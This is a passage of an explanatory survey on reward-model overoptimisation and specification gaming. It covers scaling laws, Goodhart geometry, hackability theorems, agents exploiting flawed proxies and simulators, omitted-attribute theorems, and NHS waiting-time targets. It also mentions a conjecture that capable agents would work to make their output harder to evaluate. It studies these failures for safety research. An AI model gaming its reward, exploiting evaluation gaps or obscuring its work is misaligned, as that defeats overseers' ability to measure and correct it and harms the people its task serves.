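The coefficient α determines how steeply the gold score climbs at first, and β how strongly it bends downwards. Both depend on the proxy. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, a divergence of *d*² = 4. The divergence for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so reaching the peak takes about 150 candidates. The whole gain is lost at a divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million candidates.

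Best-of-*n* moves away from the base policy very slowly. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. In the experiments, the trained policy's divergence from the base policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

Gao's team chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement-learning formula wrongly implies an infinitely steep rise at the start of training.

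They attribute the downward bend mainly to the extremal effect, because as the policy changes, its answers become less like those the proxy was trained on. They attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to the regressional effect. The experiments fit this interpretation but did not separate the two effects, so it remains plausible but unconfirmed.

#### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

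Larger proxy models gave higher gold scores and a weaker downward bend. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, and only β fell as they grew. The peak in that formula comes at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), so even a modest fall in β can change it a lot. If β drops from a third of α to a quarter, the peak comes at a *d* 2.7 times as large and is about twice as high.

Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they hardly improved on chance. Using four times as many comparisons for a single pass raised the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons gave no better score than one.

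Gao's team found that a language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy faster than one with 1.2 billion, although they had expected it to. The larger model started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The team compared only these two sizes, which are too few to establish a trend.

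Divergence was a poor measure for comparing the two methods of optimisation, because reinforcement learning diverged much further to reach the same result. When Gao's team plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. Gao's team warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

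If unfamiliar answers cause the decline, collecting new judgements on the policy's current answers should delay it. Gao's team calculated the effect of retraining the reward model at *k* equally spaced points. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is β*d* log *k* higher than with a single round. For four rounds, the gain is about 1.4β*d*. The team did not test this prediction. It can hold only up to some number of rounds, because more rounds mean a shorter distance for each, and the formula breaks down at short distances.

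#### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

A gold model makes the experiment affordable, but the results show only how well one neural network approximates another. Gao's gold and proxy models had the same GPT-3 design, so they may have shared errors that people would not make. If so, the curves could understate how far a proxy departs from human judgement.

The design also leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. Raters may prefer an answer that merely looks right, as with the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp its object. Gao's team considered this omission the main limitation of their work. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and advised caution in extrapolating the curves to systems that could do so.

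### What later measurements confirm and change

Overoptimisation also occurs in training methods that adjust the policy directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The study measured true value by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, so it again used a model's judgements in place of people's. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in this measure and may have worsened it, which suggests that the policies had exploited other features as well.

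Gao's team could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Their starting point is a simplified model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A developer has *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, and *p* is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They proved that the average gain over the base policy is at most

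σ × √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, the KL budget that lets the policy move or the comparisons that show which answers are better. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, rising by only about 2.3 units of divergence when there are ten times as many. For best-of-*n*, the useful number of candidates then grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

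Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of training data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* reached. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of *M*, the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, would raise the peak by only about 40 percent.

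The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or its square root, but they are less decisive about the exact form. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of the logarithm, and the two fits were statistically indistinguishable. For the larger proxies, trained on noise-free comparisons, the square root of the logarithm fitted better. Growth remained slow when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

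This theory explains why true reward reaches a ceiling, but not why it falls with further optimisation. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate never lowers the expected true reward. A real reward model can give unfamiliar answers high-confidence scores that are wrong, and the decline must come from such errors.

Like Gao's team, Aouad and colleagues used no human raters, and they name human preferences and full policy training as the next things to test. Some direct human evidence of the decline comes from a text-summarising experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, cited in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), in which people judged the summaries of an over-optimised policy to be worse. Heavy selection also made answers worse in some cases in Gui and colleagues' programming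 tests, where a computer could check each answer. The shape of the curve for human judgement is much less certain than the fact that true value can fall.

### Why the path turns harmful at a boundary

A reward model's errors are hard to inspect, but in small decision problems researchers can write down both the proxy and the true reward exactly. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses such problems to explain geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall as the proxy is optimised more strongly.

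A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that never choose at random. A policy's expected reward is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction through the polytope, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction.

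The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ. It is calculated after discarding any part of either reward that contributes equally to every policy. At an angle of zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. Below 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward.

In an invented example, a support robot divides its time between idling, answering calls and making repairs, so its possible policies form a triangle. The proxy reward is 2 for time spent on calls and 1 for repairs, while the true reward is 1 for calls and 2 for repairs. Idling earns nothing under either. Measured in the plane of the triangle, the angle between the two rewards is 60 degrees. At first the robot spends a third of its time on each activity, which gives a true reward of 1.

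The fastest way to increase the proxy is to replace idling with calls and leave repairs alone. This also raises the true reward, which reaches 1.33 when the robot stops idling. The policy is then at an edge of the triangle, and the proxy can increase further only if calls replace repairs. That lowers the true reward. When the robot does nothing but answer calls, the proxy is at its maximum of 2 and the true reward is back to 1.

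Neither reward function changed. The proxy agreed with the true goal until the idle time was used up, and then conflicted with it.

Reaching an edge is not always harmful. Suppose the proxy gave 1 for calls and 1.5 for repairs, which reduces the angle between the proxy and the true reward to about 11 degrees. The robot would reach the edge at a true reward of 1.6, then replace calls with repairs until the true reward reached its maximum of 2. A polytope for a realistic problem has very many faces, and an optimiser may run into one after another. It has to turn each time, and each turn may take it in a direction that lowers the true reward. The risk grows with the angle between the two rewards and with the length of optimisation.

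To see how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids, trees and problems with random transitions. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make the proxies. As they increased the optimisation pressure, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, and an engineer's proxy is not a random blend, so we cannot conclude that a fifth of practical projects will see a decline.

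### Stopping before the decline

A designer who doesn't know the true reward can also use this geometry to decide when to stop optimising, provided they are confident that the true reward's angle from the proxy is at most θ. Under Karwowski and colleagues' rule, the designer divides the proxy reward the policy is gaining per unit of distance by the fastest rate possible, and stops when this ratio falls below sin θ. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within the allowed angle would decrease.

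The robot's first proxy grows at the fastest possible rate until the robot runs out of idle time, then at half that rate. Half is below sin 60°, which is about 0.87, so the rule stops the robot at the edge, where the true reward is highest.

With the second proxy, the rate at the edge falls to about a third of its maximum. A designer who knew that the angle was 11 degrees would continue, because sin 11° is 0.19, which is below that fraction. A designer who knew only that the angle was at most 60 degrees would stop at a true reward of 1.6 and miss the rise to 2. The rule protects against the worst true reward the designer considers possible, so the designer misses gains whenever the actual true reward is more favourable.

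In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the early-stopping rule prevented every decline in the true reward, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of that reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small. The rule makes most sense where a mediocre result would be acceptable but a decline would be intolerable.

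The guarantee also depends on the estimate of θ. If the true reward lies further from the proxy than the designer believes, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from occasional expert judgements. They also note that in large environments the action frequencies the rule needs take a lot of computation and can only be approximated.

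### When a proxy can never be hacked

A designer might prefer a proxy that needs no stopping rule, because increasing it could never reduce the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. They call two reward functions *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ such that

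J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected rewards under the two functions. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are *unhackable*. A tie under one of them does not count as a disagreement.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It can rank a better and a worse result equally, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

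That safety disappears if the robot may act at random. For example, one policy might clean the attic half the time while another always cleans the kitchen. The first scores higher on the proxy, 0.5 to 0, but lower on the true reward, 0.5 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Every state must be reachable. Suppose also that the set of policies contains an open set. Two reward functions that are both non-trivial and unhackable on that set of policies must then be equivalent on it. The terms have exact meanings:

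- The set of policies **contains an open set** if it includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to that policy's action probabilities.
- A reward function is **non-trivial** if at least two policies in the set have different expected rewards.
- Two reward functions are **equivalent** if they rank all the policies in the set in the same order.

So a useful proxy is perfectly safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues state in their abstract that one of the two functions must be constant, but their theorem also allows the two to be equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies the same way, as when one function doubles every reward in the other.

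In the polytope, if the two rewards point in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, and an open set has room for a small step in any direction. The support robot can take such a step from its starting point by spending some of its repair time on calls instead. Considering only good policies doesn't prevent this, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best still contain an open set. So do the policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic.

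Skalse and colleagues' second theorem states that, for any finite set of policies, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem, showing that it fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. This special case is easy to exclude.

The 2026 paper also extends the theory from faulty rewards to faulty simulators, like the one that Sims's creatures exploited. The reward is correct in this case, but two policies may rank in opposite orders in the simulator and in reality. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies unless all the policies rank the same in both. A useful but imperfect simulator is not guaranteed to be safe even when the set of policies is finite.

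These theorems show that a proxy can be hacked, not how likely that is. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward over which of two policies is better, however small, even if no training run would reach those policies. An agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would undervalue that policy. A hackable proxy may work well for years, but its designer can't rely on the reward function alone to guarantee this and has to limit the policies available or how hard the system optimises.

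### Sudden drops in more capable agents

Gao's curves bend smoothly, so a developer who measured true value along the way could anticipate the decline. Pan and colleagues found cases where the decline was abrupt. They built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of the neural network.

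In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true reward. In four of these, the true reward dropped suddenly at some level of capability, as the agents changed strategy. Pan and colleagues call such a change a *phase transition*.

A clear example is a motorway junction where the agent controls cars joining from a slip road. The true goal includes a short average journey time, and the proxy replaces journey time with average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the motorway. Larger networks learned to stop the joining cars altogether. The motorway traffic, which greatly outnumbered them, no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the joining cars were stuck, so the average journey time rose sharply.

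Tests on the smaller networks would not have revealed this, because those networks never found the strategy. Extending the trend from weaker agents would therefore have wrongly suggested that stronger ones were safe.

Changes other than network size also reduced the true reward. Letting a traffic agent control acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. In the COVID-19 simulation, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, but its true reward fell slightly.

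Some of the nine cases are weaker evidence than others. In the motorway example, the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated, so a check might have revealed the problem. The other proxies that Pan and colleagues checked were positively correlated with the true reward, and some still led to bad results. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded, but used more insulin. This counted as a failure only because the researchers assumed that the patient wanted the cheapest treatment.

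In four cases, greater capability did not cause this harm. In one of them, the proxy rewarded an agent playing Riverraid for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a simulator fault that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

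Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often did worse, which seems to conflict with Gao's finding that a larger language model exploited the proxy no more than a smaller one. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, while Gao's models differed by a factor of five. Gao's models had also learned from human demonstrations before they were optimised against the proxy, and the larger one may mainly have imitated those demonstrations better. The effect of capability on exploitation seems to depend on whether it makes a new and harmful strategy possible.

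Pan and colleagues also tried to detect such strategies without access to the true reward. Their detectors compared each new policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had judged acceptable, and flagged large differences. A detector's score was its chance of rating a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best detector for one of the traffic tasks scored 89 percent on it, but every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks.

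## How features left out of the specification are sacrificed

A proxy can be completely accurate about everything it measures and still cause harm because of what it omits. Time, money and space used for one purpose are not available for another, so an optimiser can often raise its score by taking them from features that the score ignores. This can happen without any lucky errors, faulty simulators or unfamiliar cases.

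The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment for Edge.org, that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. For example, if the objective for a drive to the airport counts only travel time, the best solution involves speeds that endanger the passenger.

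Russell's remark needs the word "often" because some omitted features don't affect the objective. Optimising a car's arrival time pushes its speed to an extreme, but the colour of its paint has no effect on arrival time and can stay as it is. According to *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the remark is likely to hold when the system drives the *k* variables to values that would not occur naturally, but this is less obvious when they only have to reach plausible values.

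### A clinic with ten hours

Suppose an eye clinic has up to ten hours of a doctor's time each week and spends *a* hours on new patients and *b* on follow-up appointments, so *a* + *b* ≤ 10. The true goal is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra hour of one kind of care adds less than the hour before, and cutting either kind to zero is ruinous. The proxy is *a* alone. The clinic records *a* correctly, and time with new patients really is valuable.

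| Hours for new patients (the proxy) | Hours for follow-ups | True goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the doctor has six spare hours, and filling them with new patients raises both the proxy and the true goal. After that, the proxy can rise only if new patients take time from follow-ups. Once new patients take up more than about 9.58 hours, the clinic is doing worse than it did with six hours idle. Increasing their time from there to 9.99 hours raises the proxy by only 4 percent but lowers the true goal from 1.39 to −2.30.

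When follow-ups are down to 0.1 hours, another minute of them would add about a hundred times as much to the true goal as another minute with new patients, but it would add nothing to the proxy. The true goal is highest, at 3.22, when the ten hours are split evenly.

The support robot in the previous section also did well until its idle time ran out, but its proxy gave repairs half the weight of calls. The clinic's proxy gives follow-ups no weight, so it would not stop an optimiser from cutting them even while the doctor still had spare hours. The early rise in the table depends on the clinic using those hours before cutting follow-ups.

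### When the loss has no limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved general results about situations like this. In their model, the world has *L* attributes that a person values, and more of any attribute is better. A shared constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some of the attributes but ignores at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint permits, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum.

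Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this is not necessarily bad. If the clinic's true goal were *a* + *b*, an hour of either kind of care would always be worth the same, so spending all ten hours on new patients would be as good as any other full timetable.

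The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, which here means that they do not extend to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. When this condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy leaves the person at or below any given level of utility, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary. If it fails, the robot can maximise at least one incomplete proxy while repeatedly returning to states above some fixed level of utility.

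In the clinic example, the outcome depends on the floor, the minimum time guaranteed for follow-ups. If the floor is two hours, the optimiser stops at a true goal of 2.77. If it is half an hour, the optimiser stops at 1.56, which is still better than the starting point. At six minutes almost all the value is gone, and as the floor approaches zero the loss grows without limit.

Diminishing returns usually cause such losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the shared constraint that the increase uses up. In the clinic, the sensitivities are 1/*a* and 1/*b*. The compactness condition holds if, as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and falls towards zero. This result assumes that utility and the constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the amount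 of the constraint used by an extra unit never falls below some positive minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with an imaginary content feed. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimises this proxy, total utility rises, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting level whichever two attributes they choose. If no attribute can go below zero, the highest proxy score gives a total utility of about 14.1, compared with 20 for an even split.

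This calculation describes an invented platform, so it isn't evidence about a real one. The theorems also assume that the robot optimises to the end and that all the attributes compete for the same resources. A real system may stop early, and some of what people value may not compete with its objective.

### Freezing the omissions or updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways to prevent the loss. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility, because nothing else has changed. The clinic would keep its two hours of follow-ups and finish at 2.77, short of the best possible 3.22. But the robot must then protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed for it.

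In the other approach, the person watches the robot and changes its proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing against the worst possible robot, which might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person could react. The safest choice with such a robot is to switch it off at once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it wastes no resources and gives up an omitted attribute only when doing so raises the proxy. If the person puts the attributes with the highest sensitivities in the proxy, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. The person has to choose again as the sensitivities change, and the robot has to move slowly enough for the person to keep up.

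Suppose the clinic's manager sees that eight hours are going to new patients and two to follow-ups. The manager compares the sensitivities, 0.125 for new patients and 0.5 for follow-ups, and switches the proxy to follow-ups. The true goal then rises until the split is even, and falls after that. If the manager doesn't look again until new patients get two hours and follow-ups get eight, the true goal will be back at its starting value of 2.77.

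Combining both approaches gives a stronger guarantee. If the robot freezes every attribute except the most and least sensitive, and the person keeps updating which two those are, the process converges on the best possible state. This requires diminishing returns, a robot that does not interfere with the updates, and a person who can work out the sensitivities, which means knowing about every attribute that matters.

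### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists had studied the same problem among employees. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure well. In one of their examples, paying a teacher for pupils' scores on tests of basic skills draws the teacher's attention away from higher-level thinking, which is much harder to test. A factory worker paid per item has a similar incentive to neglect the machine. Because pay affects which duties workers focus on as well as how hard they work, an employer may do better with a flat wage than with a strong reward for the measurable part of the job.

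Adding more measures does not necessarily solve this. Bevan and Hood (2006) write in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that neither a few good measures nor a larger number of poor ones will remove the distortion.

Fryer and Holden (2013) tested the effect of such incentives in a randomised experiment in fifty American public schools. Pupils, parents and teachers received money when pupils mastered mathematics objectives. Achievement rose in mathematics and fell in reading. Because the experiment was randomised, this is strong evidence that the payments caused the fall in reading. Two years after the payments ended, pupils who had started with high test scores were still ahead in mathematics and no worse in reading. Pupils who had started with low scores had no lasting gain in mathematics and were still behind in reading.

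### Does an agent with more tools neglect more?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied Holmström and Milgrom's approach to AI agents. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of the agent's work has *N* dimensions, and *N* is at least two.
- The evaluation covers only *K* of them, and *K* is less than *N*.
- The agent's division of effort responds to the evaluation.
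- The agent has a limited amount of effort.
- Tools can interact. With *T* tools, *N* is at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2, where α is the share of pairs that interact in a way that matters.

Let *w* be the weight of a dimension in the true goal, *r* its weight in the evaluation, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, the degree to which the evaluation rather than the true goal drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then behaves as if an evaluated dimension had the weight λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, and any other dimension the weight (1 − λ)*w*. The *distortion index* is this weight divided by *w*. It equals 1 − λ for every dimension that the evaluation misses and is higher for every dimension it covers.

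Suppose a coding agent's work should pass its tests and be easy to read, and the two matter equally. The evaluation gives the tests their proper weight but ignores readability, and λ is 0.5. The indices are then 1 for tests and 0.5 for readability. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the tests and 20 percent into readability. The result is worth about 5 percent less than with an even split.

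Wang and Huang proved that unevaluated dimensions get less effort than they would under the best possible division of effort. The proof requires at least one evaluated dimension, diminishing returns and some effort going to every dimension. The theorem does not imply that training makes the agent worse than before. In the example, the loss is modest.

Whether an evaluated dimension gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. Wang and Huang state that an evaluated dimension with an index below 1 gets too little, but there are counterexamples. If the evaluation's weight on tests falls from 1 to 0.8, the index for tests drops to 0.9, yet tests still get 76 percent of the agent's effort, well above the ideal half.

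#### Testing the claim about tools

Wang and Huang claim that reward hacking grows worse without limit as an agent gets more tools. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and a hundred create at least 5,050. Five checks per tool would then cover at most 91 percent of the dimensions with ten tools, but at most 10 percent with a hundred. The share covered approaches zero whenever the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

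This follows almost directly from the assumptions. Wang and Huang defend the assumption about budgets by observing that connecting a new tool takes roughly the same amount of work each time, while checking how it interacts with all the existing tools takes more work with each tool added. That is reasonable if every interaction needs a separate check, but a single test of the finished work may catch faults in hundreds of interactions.

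Wang and Huang reply that a single score covers only one dimension, however complex the evaluator, but their own model contains a counterexample. Its true goal is a single number calculated from all *N* dimensions, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. A score's usefulness depends on which qualities affect it and how strongly, which can't be determined by counting the numbers the evaluator outputs.

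Harm does not necessarily grow as coverage falls, either. If the evaluation covers nothing, every dimension has the same index and the agent divides its effort ideally. The table gives the loss for an agent with 100 equally important dimensions, again with λ at 0.5 and quality growing with the square root of effort. In the middle column, each evaluated dimension keeps an evaluation weight of 1. In the last column, the evaluation spreads a total weight of 100 over the dimensions it covers.

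| Dimensions evaluated, out of 100 | Loss if each keeps the same weight | Loss if the total weight stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 11% |
| 10 | 4% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 80% |

The harm grows only if the pressure to score well stays strong as coverage shrinks, so that the pressure is concentrated on fewer dimensions. This may be realistic, because a developer can train an agent just as hard on a narrow test as on a broad one, but it is an extra assumption that is not among Wang and Huang's axioms. They propose giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring the qualities the evaluation leaves out. That experiment would help settle the matter, but they did not run it.

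Wang and Huang also conjecture that an agent above some *capability threshold* would spend part of its effort making its work harder to evaluate, and that further gains in capability could then leave the developer worse off. An agent below the threshold would put all its effort into the task, even if it divided that effort badly. They call this a conjecture because it needs stronger assumptions than their axioms and part of the proof is missing.

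### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

From 2001, England's Department of Health published an annual star rating for each organisation in the National Health Service. The rating combined about 50 measures into a single score, and a few key targets, many for waiting times, mattered most. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers of poorly rated hospitals risked public humiliation and dismissal.

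Reported waiting times improved. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, but between April and June 2004 only 5.3 percent did. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had officially waited more than twelve months for a planned admission. The share was 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, where governments did not use star ratings.

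Some of the improvement may not have been real. In 2004–05, official figures recorded 96 percent of emergency patients as getting through within four hours, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients reported this. Besides these measurement problems, the target caused other harms because of what it omitted.

The worst case that Bevan and Hood describe closely resembles the clinic example. The target for eye patients covered the wait for a first appointment but not the wait for follow-ups. One hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. The hospital's incident forms recorded that 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003) identifies the hospital as Bristol Eye Hospital and describes the harm more cautiously, as 25 people who went blind or lost some of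 their sight.

The parliamentary committee learned of the case from an eye surgeon in Bristol and publicised it. Its chairman, Tony Wright, later complained in a debate (Hansard, 2004) that news reports had inflated the number of victims from tens to hundreds and then thousands. The case is good evidence that a hospital can sacrifice an omitted feature with terrible results, but it is not evidence of how many hospitals did so.

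Targets also left out how care was distributed. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and critics alleged that some moved their depots from rural areas to towns to meet the target. That would have raised the overall percentage while rural patients waited longer. A later English target, for treatment within 18 weeks of referral, likewise did not distinguish between a patient who waited two weeks and one who waited seventeen. Medical Xpress' *Strong evidence of 'threshold effect' for NHS 18-week waiting list target* (2023) reports an analysis which found that hospital activity concentrated on patients approaching the deadline and tailed off afterwards. The researchers suggested that clinical need may have come second.

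Broader evidence from emergency departments is more favourable. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman looked across all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006 for gaming and for effort substitution, in which staff put less effort into whatever the target does not measure. They found large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the harmful side effects critics had predicted.

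Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) found in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that an omitted feature even improved. The four-hour target did not count deaths, yet among the patients it affected, deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent and time in the emergency department fell by 21 minutes on average. But the target distorted some decisions, since doctors ordered more tests and admitted some patients to wards mainly to meet the time limit.

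The target applied to the whole country, so Gruber and colleagues had no comparison group. They used the spike in departures just before four hours to estimate what waiting times would have been without the target. Their result therefore assumes that the patients whom doctors hurried through were similar to the others, and the two groups were similar in the characteristics the researchers could check. The fall in deaths varied with how ill patients were but not with how crowded the wards were. This suggests that shorter waits saved lives and the extra admissions did not.

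Extra money may also explain why the targets did not do more harm. *Fact or Fiction?*, an article from the Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, notes that large increases in funding made rapid improvement easier. The extra funding corresponds to the doctor's spare hours in the clinic example. The article also reports that some services reorganised around what the targets measured, at the expense of other things.

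### When omission is harmless

New and returning patients at the eye hospital needed the same doctors, so the hospital could shorten one group's wait by lengthening the other's. In the emergency departments, by contrast, a shorter wait was itself good for many patients. When an omitted feature is a *complement* of the measured one, meaning that improving one improves the other, optimising the proxy helps both.

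A designer can sometimes create this relationship. Suppose the eye clinic counted only patients who had completed both a first appointment and a follow-up, and that each appointment took the same time. An optimiser would choose five hours of each, even though the measure did not count follow-up hours separately. Most complements are less exact. Wang and Huang note that effort on a measured quality can also improve others, but some neglect remains wherever the overlap is incomplete.

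Omitting a feature is also harmless when the optimiser gains nothing by sacrificing it. If a second doctor handled all the follow-ups and could not see new patients, cutting follow-ups would not raise the proxy. Holmström and Milgrom recommended separating tasks in this way where possible, for instance by having different teachers teach basic skills and higher-level thinking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem then does not apply, because it requires the omitted feature to compete with the specified ones for the same resource.

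An optimiser that gains nothing by harming a feature also gains nothing by protecting it, so it may sacrifice the feature when preserving it interferes with the objective. A robot carrying boxes across a room gains nothing by breaking a vase, but if the vase stands on the shortest path, avoiding it takes extra time. A firm minimum, such as a legally required number of follow-up hours, protects a feature more reliably, provided that the optimiser cannot get round it.

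### Perverse instantiation

Russell made his remark in an Edge.org discussion that was partly a response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom considers the extreme case of omission, and uses the term *perverse instantiation* for specification gaming by a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human.

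In Bostrom's example, a system given the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each correction protects one more variable, but the system can still sacrifice those the specification leaves out.

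Employers do not tell comedians not to paralyse the audience's facial muscles, because comedians have no practical way to do so. Much of what people leave out of instructions is safe for this reason. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the comedian's limited abilities put a high floor under the omitted attributes. A more capable system could push those attributes lower to gain on the specified ones, a trade that nobody had previously needed to forbid.

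A more capable system could also produce a specified feature without the unspecified one that usually accompanies it. Jokes and good company produce both smiles and happiness, but electrodes in the motor cortex would produce only smiles.

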